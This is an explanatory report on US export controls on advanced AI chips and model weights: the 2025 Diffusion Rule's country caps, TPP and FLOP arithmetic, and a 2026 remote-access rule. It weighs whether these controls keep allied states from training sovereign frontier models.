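# US limits on AI chips and models, and whether they stop allies from building their own superintelligence

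## Chips, models and what a sovereign superintelligence would be

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run mostly on chips that American companies design, and American companies trained many of the systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper, estimates that the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Washington used the American position to restrict chip sales to China in 2022, and extended the restrictions to much of the Middle East in 2023. In January 2025 it announced caps on chip exports to most of the world, including partners, but never enforced them. Since then it has required licences for shipments to several partner countries, and in June 2026 it issued an order that led one American developer to switch off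 two of its models worldwide.

Critics say that such limits let partner states use AI in their hospitals, banks and ministries but not build frontier systems of their own. Some think the US government wants this outcome. To judge whether the critics are right, readers need some technical and legal vocabulary and a fairly precise idea of what a country must be able to do before its AI counts as sovereign.

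### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of mathematical operations. Engineers design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and write it as code. Before training, the program produces gibberish. During training, it processes huge amounts of data while an optimisation algorithm scores its outputs and gradually adjusts its numerical parameters, called the model weights, until the outputs become useful.

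The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and applies export controls, explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it guards the weights in particular because developers often publish their architectures and code. Outsiders can often reconstruct whatever isn't published, which BIS said may be far easier than training a new set of weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most leading American developers keep theirs on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can end that access whenever they choose or their government tells them to. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can take back the copies afterward.

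Training a model and running it take very different amounts of compute, a word that covers both the chips and the calculation they perform. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts still tend to use as a unit of measure, holds 80 gigabytes, so 35 of them can store one copy of the model, with some more needed for working memory. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the working unit of frontier compute in 2026 as a cluster of 100,000 chips that costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts.

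So a limit on chip imports could in principle stop a country from training frontier models but still let it run them. In practice the two are harder to separate, because one copy of a model can serve only a limited number of people at once. A country whose whole civil service uses AI agents all day might need as many chips to run them as a developer needs for a large training run.

### FLOP and TPP

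People who compare training runs count the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. To estimate it, multiply four things together:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so suppose each one averages 40 per cent of its peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take one H100 about 8,000 years, or 100,000 of them 29 days. In 2025, BIS chose 10²⁶ operations as the threshold above which it would control the weights of closed models.

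Export rules measure the chip instead of the run. Their unit is total processing performance, or TPP, and Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. For the H100, 2 × MacTOPS is 989, and multiplying that by a bit length of 16 gives about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because a chip can trade precision for speed. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its score is the same either way.

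TPP can be added up across chips, so officials can set a single limit on the total TPP in a building or a whole country. For example, the BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At 15,800 TPP per H100, it comes to about 760.

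TPP measures a rate, though, while FLOP measures an amount of work, so a small cluster can reach any total if its owner waits long enough. A cap on TPP makes training take longer for a would-be frontier developer, and a developer who needs three years for a run that takes a competitor one month will finish with an obsolete model.

### How an export licence works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, whose list of controlled items includes AI chips (3A090) and the computers that contain them (4A090). Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The rules also cover resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single country. The company making the transfer applies for the licence. The buyer's government may lobby but has no formal part in the decision.

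Rules usually tell officials in advance whether to favour approving or denying a licence application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a specific reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. The Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule that sorted countries into three groups and capped chip exports to the middle one, used both. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a presumption of approval for many countries up to the cap and a presumption of denial for more sensitive ones. Under case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption either way. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips bound for China into this category if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes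 per second. An H100 is within both limits.

A licence exception goes further than a presumption of approval because it lets a seller ship without applying, as long as the deal meets written conditions. The difference is large for a country planning a data centre. Under a presumption of approval, the seller must still file an application, wait for a decision and accept any conditions BIS attaches, and BIS can suspend or revoke the licence after granting it.

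US export controls also cover chips made abroad, which matters because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips. An H100 can go from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Warsaw without touching US soil, but US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under the export regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or whose major components are. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, an American design, American design software or American-designed factory equipment is enough, even if the item contains nothing from the United States.

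An Nvidia chip meets that test in several ways. More important for allies, a chip that a European company designed for itself would probably meet it too. Chip engineers nearly everywhere use American design software, and TSMC uses American machines, so a country can't escape the rules just by not buying from Nvidia. However, section 734.9 states that many foreign-made items subject to the regulations need no licence, depending on where they are going, who will use them and for what purpose.

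### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

In the research literature, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a system. Since the autumn of 2026 the term has also had a second meaning, which makes American documents harder to interpret.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order instructing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Tom's Hardware's *Trump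 tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that the label would confuse people because scientists already used it for something else.

The same confusion appears in the export rules and in writing about them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a note on the November 2026 rule, calls AI chips "US Super Intelligence semiconductors". *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide to the same rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the weights of AI models "SI model weights", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. The rule also exempts certain "SI tools" that rank products for shoppers. The Commerce Department told CBS News, in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, that the United States leads in "super intelligence technology", meaning AI.

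A routine chip regulation is not evidence that Washington is rationing superintelligence, though someone who took the phrase literally could read it as an admission of that. The phrase's meaning may change again, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition that reflects more advanced capabilities.

A sovereign superintelligence is a system that is superintelligent, in the older and stricter sense of the word, and that a state can train, run and keep improving without another state's permission. A government that obtained the weights of a finished superintelligence, and enough chips to run it, would be in a powerful position for a while. But if it could not train the successor, it would still depend on whoever could, unless the system itself found a way around the shortage of chips.

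No superintelligence exists, so the argument about allies is in practice about training frontier models. It assumes that superintelligence would come first from the developers with the best models and the largest training runs. This is plausible, and BIS attributes part of the progress in AI to dramatic increases in computing power. But if someone found an algorithmic route that needed much less computing power, chip limits would hold back both allies and adversaries less.

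### Six levels of national capability

Governments announce "sovereign AI" programmes that differ widely in what they buy, so it helps to sort them by what they let a country do. The costs below are mostly rough estimates by Woodward and Rogoyski, accurate to within an order of magnitude.

| Level | What the country does | Rough cost | What a foreign government can still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
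| 1. Subscription | Uses a foreign company's model over the internet | Usage fees | The service itself, within days |
| 2. Running | Serves an open-weight model from machines at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | More chips, replacement chips, future weights |
| 3. Adapting | Trains an open-weight model further on its own data | Single-digit millions per model, besides the machines | The same as at level 2 |
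| 4. Own training | Trains a model from scratch, some way behind the frontier | From single-digit millions upwards | Chips in larger numbers |
| 5. Frontier training | Trains a model that ranks among the most capable | Hundreds of millions per training programme in 2026, besides a cluster costing billions | The large cluster |
| 6. Staying there | Does it again with each generation | On past trends, 2.4 to 3.5 times more each year | Every new generation of chips |

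Moving from the first level to the second adds the most security for the money. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it if a foreign government cuts off a subscription service, as happened in June 2026. But the ministry still depends on someone continuing to publish good weights. Chinese companies now lead in publishing them, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future releases as easily as Washington restricts its own companies' models.

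Most national programmes end up at Level 3, fine-tuning an open-weight model for a national language or a public service. Level 4 is more ambitious. The Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates are the usual example, and India has backed Sarvam's models for Indian languages. The compute needed to build at this level keeps falling. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, so the same result takes about 35 per cent of the original compute a year later. They conclude that a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's.

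Level 5 is hard to sustain because it is defined relative to what everyone else is doing. A model that would have astonished people in 2024 does not qualify in 2026. If the cost of a leading training run keeps multiplying by 2.4 to 3.5 each year, a country that matched the leaders once would have to pay 14 to 43 times as much to match them again three years later. Woodward and Rogoyski think this growth may be slowing as power, money and data run short. Even at half the pace, few treasuries could plan for the increase.

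Ordinary applications, which end at level 3, involve using, adapting or serving existing models in business, government and science. Training a modest model of one's own, at level 4, goes beyond them but is well short of what the critics say Washington withholds. Ordinary applications can be important. They include sorting hospital scans and looking for intruders in a power company's network, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts find most of the economic value of AI in running models. A country held at level 3 could be rich, modern and well defended against common threats, but it would lack the means to make the next model.

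Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, and Christopher Ahlberg, a co-founder of the intelligence company Recorded Future, published *The Two Empires of AI* in February 2026. The essay argues that a state is sovereign in AI only if it can design, train, operate, secure and deploy foundational systems, good enough for national defence, "without external permission or dependence". Having access to powerful tools or building applications on them doesn't count. Tugendhat and Ahlberg find that only the United States and China appear to have what this requires.

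Woodward and Rogoyski ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition. They advise smaller states to secure their ability to run models, their data and their laws, and not to attempt frontier training. The two pairs of authors are worried about different dangers. Level 2 is a decent answer to the sudden loss of a foreign service. But levels 2 to 4 hardly help a state that has no superintelligence when another state does, so the stricter definition is the relevant one for that danger.

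The definition is a little too strict. Taken literally, "or dependence" excludes the United States, which relies on Taiwanese factories and on Dutch machines for printing the finest circuits. Whether a country needs another's permission is a better test, but that is also a matter of degree. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could in theory refuse the United States something it needs, though neither would want to face the consequences.

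### A campus abroad and a laboratory in London

Two cases show how badly geography predicts the level a country has reached.

Suppose that an American cloud company builds a campus with 100,000 advanced chips in an allied country. The campus draws local electricity, and a developer could train a frontier model there. The host's own level hardly changes, because it depends more on who owns the chips than on where they are. The American company decides who rents the chips, its American customers hold the weights, and US export law governs the replacement parts. Local ministries that buy time on the chips are customers, at level 1 or perhaps level 2, depending on whether they hold the weights of the models they run. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the Diffusion Rule, regarded such sites as an American asset because, in its view, US developers may need large clusters abroad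 for the United States to keep its lead. The November 2026 rule likewise exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements from the licences it requires for chips sent to five named countries.

A country that hosts a data centre gets jobs, tax revenue, fast connections and the ability to cut the power. Its government might also bargain for a reserved share of the chips, with the right to train whatever it likes on them. That right would do more for its sovereignty than the location of the building. Without it, a national data centre can leave a country about as dependent as before. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that national data centres built to escape American cloud platforms mostly shift the exposure to another layer of American technology.

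The London case is Google DeepMind, which British researchers and a New Zealander founded as DeepMind in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Unlike the campus, it has people who know how to train a frontier model. Britain therefore has level 5 skills, but the British state can't direct them because an American parent company governs the laboratory. "The building is in King's Cross. The sovereignty is in Mountain View," write Tugendhat and Ahlberg. They expect that in an emergency US export rules would bind the laboratory too.

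That last point has become less hypothetical since they wrote it. The June 2026 order covered foreign persons everywhere, at first including the developer's own foreign staff. A similar order to Google could, on its face, bar British employees in London from working with a model they had helped to build. Britain is still better placed than the campus host in one respect, because employees can resign. A group of them could start a British company using what they know, but they would leave the weights, code and chips behind and need somebody to pay for a new cluster. Tugendhat and Ahlberg think Britain lacks the money and energy for that, and they take the 2014 sale as proof.

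### What the charge against Washington needs

The complaint that US limits keep allies from building superintelligence combines four claims. Each needs different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the next.

1. The limits allow less compute than frontier training requires.
2. Access to finished models does not make up for this.
3. Allies would build frontier systems if the limits were gone.
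4. The United States set the limits for that reason.

Arithmetic can settle most of the first question, but only for a given country in a given year. The country matters because "ally" covers a wide range of countries in this debate. The Diffusion Rule exempted eighteen close partners from its country caps, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, so the caps can't have kept those four from the frontier. It put Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates in a middle group that was capped. The year matters because the compute used for a leading model keeps growing, so a fixed cap that looks generous when officials write it may look restrictive two years later.

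The second claim depends on what a country wants frontier AI for. If it wants productive companies and good public services, a subscription to the best American model may serve it better than a second-rate model of its own. That depends heavily on the subscription being reliable, and a country doesn't learn how to train the next system by subscribing to this one.

The third is the hardest to test, because it concerns a world that nobody has observed. Tugendhat and Ahlberg list elite talent, energy and financial depth as the requirements of AI sovereignty. If a country lacks these, lifting every US limit would change little. But investors have little reason to fund a frontier laboratory that may not be able to buy its chips. The present scarcity of such laboratories in allied countries is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the limits, or the expectation of them, could have caused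 some of it.

Only the fourth claim is about motive, and it is independent of the others. The United States could hold allies back by accident while aiming at China, or it could want to hold them back and fail. Motive matters because an ally held back by accident can ask for an exemption and may well get it. If the United States means to hold it back, asking is pointless, and the sensible course is to build without relying on the Americans or to bargain with something they need.

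### The measures in order

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* divides American policy since 2018 into a "protect" track of controls and a "promote" track of partnerships, which presidents of both parties have pursued at the same time. The dates below mainly concern the "protect" track. They also support the observation in Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?*, an Indian commentary on the June 2026 order, that control has moved from the chips to the models themselves.

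- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- October 2023: BIS extends restrictions to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and other countries to stop Chinese buyers from going through them, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) records.
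- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the Diffusion Rule, with its caps for the middle group of countries.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, while leaving the older controls in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department requires licences before foreign persons can use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic.
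- November 2026: BIS formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, restricts remote access to advanced chips and requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

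## The 2025 country caps and how they worked

The Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The Trump administration dropped it two days before the 15 May compliance deadline, so nobody had to obey its caps. The caps still matter to the argument about allies because BIS specified how much compute each partner could have and on what terms.

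Until then, a seller needed a licence to ship AI chips to some destinations, such as China and Saudi Arabia, but not to Poland or Portugal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules so that every export of an advanced chip, to anywhere in the world, would require a licence unless an exception applied. A chip counted as advanced if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high enough performance density. An H100, at about 15,800, had more than three times the 4,800 threshold. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for these chips to deliveries worldwide, so the licence requirement would cover chips made in Taiwan.

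### Three groups of countries

The exempted group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company with both its premises and its headquarters in this group could buy an unlimited number of chips. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass them on to companies from outside the group without permission, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the largest closed models. Only buyers of about 16,000 H100s or more had to submit the certificate to BIS.

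BIS kept its existing presumption of denial, the strictest treatment, for Macau and the 22 states under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists these states, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti.

Every other country, roughly 150 of them, fell into the middle group, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32. BIS gave two criteria for exemption, which were that the government had taken measures to stop advanced technology from leaking to adversaries and that local companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not explain which of these Poland, Portugal or Israel had failed to meet.

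The rules depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. A company headquartered in Poland could not use the German exemption for a data centre in Frankfurt. It would have needed a licence, and the regulation was poorly drafted on which licensing terms applied. One paragraph gave a presumption of approval to any shipment bound for Germany, while the next applied the middle-tier limits to any buyer headquartered in a middle-tier country.

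### The national allocation

BIS gave each country in the middle group, including Malta and India, the same default allocation of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. Perkins Coie converts this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and dividing by the H100's 15,800 TPP gives the same number.

The figure was a ceiling on the installed total, not an annual quota. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and chips that failed, went missing or left the country no longer counted. BIS would presume in favour of granting licences until the total reached the ceiling, and then apply a policy of denial.

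Each application needed a purchase order for the chips, and the licence would normally last one year instead of the usual four. These rules made it hard for a seller to reserve part of a country's allocation for customers who might never buy. BIS planned to post running totals on its website and to hold annual reviews of the allocations for later years with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

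A government could as much as double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. BIS did not specify what the assurances had to contain. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks with each country, and a seller could prompt them by including the names of foreign officials to contact in its licence application. When the rule was published, no countries were listed as having given such assurances.

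### Small orders

Most universities, hospitals and ordinary companies would have bought too few chips for the national limit to affect them. Any buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. These purchases did not count towards the national limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

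The conditions were fairly light. The buyer had to certify that it was within its annual limit. The seller had to ship directly, without a distributor, and report any shipment above about 200 H100s. BIS counted purchases by ultimate owner, so a conglomerate could not multiply its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. But 30 unrelated buyers could have imported 51,000 H100s in a single year, more than their country's default allocation for three years. Those chips would have been split among 30 separate clusters, which would work for ordinary applications but be of little use for one large training run.

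The rule had two further exceptions. Private companies could import chips to build into servers or store for resale without using up the host country's allocation. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, could go to the middle group without a licence.

### Two authorisations for data centres

A company that wanted more could ask BIS to vet it in advance. If BIS approved, sellers could ship to the company's data centres without applying for a licence each time. BIS offered universal and national versions of this status.

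Only companies headquartered in the exempted group, or with an ultimate parent there, could apply for the universal version, and this included American companies. A single authorisation covered data centres anywhere outside the embargoed states. The company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its total AI computing power inside the exempted group, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

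The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, put the 7 per cent share at probably hundreds of thousands of chips. Only the very largest cloud companies could reach that number, since 200,000 chips are 7 per cent of a fleet of nearly three million. Because the share grew with a company's fleet, there was no fixed limit on how many chips an American company could keep in Poland, although there was one on how many Polish companies could buy under ordinary licences.

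The national version was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed notes that it covered one country at a time, so a company had to apply again for each new location. BIS set a ceiling for each company in each country, and raised it on a published schedule:

| Quarter | Ceiling per company per country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
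|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The caps are running totals, not yearly additions. BIS forecast the clusters that the largest models would need and set the caps about 12 months behind that forecast.

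Several validated companies could operate in one country, each with the full ceiling, and none of their chips counted against the 790 million TPP. From the second quarter of 2025, one validated Polish company could have owned more than Poland's default allocation. The name "country caps" is slightly misleading because the caps applied to companies that had not gone through vetting. A country whose companies all qualified would have had no fixed national total.

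Qualifying was hard. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required data centres to meet the standard the US government applies to its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Server rooms could not have windows. A company had to remove advanced Chinese chips and certain Chinese network equipment from its supply chain, and follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology even though it was not American. Every six months it had to give BIS a list of its customers. It also had to show that it could prove the chips had not moved, for instance by timing how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

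A foreign company could not necessarily get approved on its own. BIS wrote in one passage that it "may" seek assurances from the host government first, but in another it required an arrangement between the two governments. BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days but set no such target for national status.

The restriction on training matters more to the argument about superintelligence than all the chip counts. Without permission from BIS, no validated company could train a closed model using 10²⁶ operations or more in a middle-tier country, or rent chips for that purpose to a company headquartered in one. This applied to American cloud companies as well as Polish ones. Validated companies could still run models for customers anywhere in the middle group. They could also fine-tune a model above the threshold, as long as this took no more than a quarter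 of the operations used to train the original.

The schedule therefore overstates what a national company could have done with its chips. By 2027 the company might have owned 320,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine days at 40 per cent of peak speed, but it would still have had to ask the US government for permission before starting.

### The control on model weights

The 10²⁶ threshold came from the other half of the rule, which required a licence to export the weights of any closed model of that size. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the exempted group. Companies headquartered inside the group could receive the weights without a licence and store them in any country not under embargo, if the building met the security standards. An American developer could have kept its best model on its own servers in Warsaw, but would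 have had to overcome the presumption of denial to sell the weights to a Polish company. The rule did not restrict use of the model over the internet.

BIS also told developers how to count. In a simple dense network, each piece of training data costs six operations per parameter, two on the forward pass and four on the backward pass that adjusts the weights:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × pieces of training data

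Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay under it by training a small model on text that a huge one had written. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a huge model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the huge model's weights were also secret, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too.

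Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold and judged that, for the moment, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Anyone could also train a published model further and keep the result private without coming under the control, if the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the specified training compute, whichever was higher.

A second part of the exemption would have weakened the control over time. It exempted any closed model whose developer had used less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model. BIS did not limit this comparison to American models, so a Chinese company could have loosened the US export control by releasing a better open-weight model.

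BIS applied the weight control to models that foreigners trained abroad if they used chips under its jurisdiction, which in practice meant nearly all advanced chips. A Polish developer that trained a closed model in Warsaw using 10²⁶ operations would have needed an American licence to transfer the weights to a company in Prague, or even to another company in Warsaw, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The developer would not have needed a licence to publish the weights openly.

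BIS ended its conditions for validated companies with a sentence protecting the "intentional publication" of weights. The text doesn't settle whether a validated Polish company could have trained a giant model after all by committing to publish it, and BIS never had to decide because the rule never operated.

### A Polish company that wants 20,000 H100s

Suppose the rule had taken effect as planned and a company in Kraków wanted 20,000 H100s in the summer of 2025 to train its own language and scientific models. The order would come to 316 million TPP.

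The exception for small orders helps little, because at 1,700 chips a year the company would not receive its last H100s until 2036.

An ordinary licence looks much better. Nvidia or a server maker applies with the purchase order and can expect approval, because the order takes up only 40 per cent of Poland's allocation. The company doesn't have to close off any windows in its building. The regulation also doesn't bar it from passing 10²⁶ operations, as it did validated companies, although BIS could have written a similar condition into the licence. The main difficulty is that other Polish buyers draw on the same allocation, which has room for only one more cluster of this size. If the Polish government gave the security assurances and got the full increase, there would be room for about five clusters in total.

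If the company obtains national status, it can have all 20,000 chips at once and still be 60,000 below that quarter's ceiling, leaving Poland's allocation for others. It can also keep growing. In return, it accepts the security regime and inspections, gives BIS its customer list, and needs BIS's agreement for large closed training runs. It may also have to wait for the Polish and US governments to reach an arrangement.

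A company with its headquarters in Kraków and a Polish parent cannot get universal status, but it could still rent chips from an American cloud company that has the status and a data centre in Poland. To place 20,000 H100s there within the 7 per cent limit, the cloud company would need about 286,000 worldwide, which the largest providers could manage. The Kraków company could then use the rented chips to train any model that takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a French or British group bought the Kraków company, it would technically become eligible for universal status, but the buyer would need the same 286,000 chips, and few companies outside the United States had close to that many.

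Renting computing power in the United States would not have avoided the training limit either. An American provider could lawfully have trained a larger closed model there for the Polish customer, but sending it the weights would have required a licence, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS told cloud companies to treat such a customer as a warning sign and ask whether it planned to take the model home. If it did, the company was to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to apply for one.

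At this size the ordinary licence was probably the best choice, and the caps would have inconvenienced the company without stopping it. They would have constrained it more when it wanted a second or third cluster, because it could keep growing in Poland only by accepting a limit on what it could train.

### Reactions in January 2025

The European Commission objected on 13 January, the day the White House announced the rule. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, its trade commissioner, said they were concerned about restrictions on chip exports to selected member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also protested. The rule was awkward for the EU because it treated member states differently within a single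 market. A German company would have needed US permission to resell its chips to a Czech one.

The companies that sell chips and computing power were blunter. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, had attacked the plan earlier that month and predicted that it would give Chinese companies much of the world market. Both companies stood to lose sales. Nvidia makes most of the chips in question, and Oracle rents out computing power from data centres around the world, where the 7 per cent limit would have restricted its choice of sites. Their forecasts could still be right, but they need support from people with no financial interest in the rule.

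*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rule gave middle-tier countries a reason to turn to open-source AI, where China could present itself as the patron. The rule was meant to lock in the American advantage, but it might then have created a rival set of technologies. Defenders of the rule answered that it affected only a handful of countries, because most AI data centres were already in the United States and the exempted countries. CSIS replied that this badly understated the damage to countries such as India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

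The two sides were partly talking about different clusters. Few existing ones would have exceeded the limits, but many planned ones would have. Chinese companies did go on to lead in open-weight models, but the caps never applied, so this is not good evidence for the prediction that the caps would have caused it.

### Suspension and repeal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, 48 hours before exporters would have had to comply, according to the research company Kharon. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with other countries. The European Commission had made an argument similar to the last of these in January. Commerce promised a replacement.

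The announcement was a press release, which does not change a regulation. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the formal notice was still to come, and that in the meantime Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told his staff not to enforce the rule. The rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, remained part of the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies as having to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect.

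BIS tried once in early 2026 to finish replacing the Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The official agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler framework. Foreign governments could not tell from this which portions would be kept.

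The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the Diffusion Rule, which had set the country caps, in its November 2026 rule on remote access. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA quotes the new rule's text, in which BIS acknowledged that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's alert, treats the repeal as one provision among several. BIS's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the repeal.

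BIS therefore never refused a shipment because a country had used up its allocation, and trade figures cannot show a direct effect of the caps. Any effect came from what investors and buyers expected. In early 2025, an investor considering funding a large cluster in Poland or India had to plan for a ceiling that would last until the end of 2027. After May, the investor could assume the ceiling was gone but had to guess for another 18 months what would replace it. The expected caps may also have increased orders for a while, since buyers in Warsaw could order without a licence until 15 May and had a reason to hurry. Both effects are plausible, but their size is unknown, and no statistics would record a laboratory that the caps had deterred someone from founding.

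## What a capped country could have trained

The Diffusion Rule set exact allocations, which allow a test of the first of the four claims, that US limits allow less compute than frontier training requires. The default national allocation was enough for one of the largest training runs in the world by the standards of early 2025, but it would have been far too small for a frontier run by 2027.

### From TPP to a training run

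CSIS converts the default allocation of 790 million TPP to 49,901 H100s. Suppose a single owner uses all of them at 40 per cent of peak speed to train a model for 90 days. That is a realistic length for a large run, since OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

49,900 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 = 1.97 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

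90 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds

1.97 × 10¹⁹ × 7.78 × 10⁶ = 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

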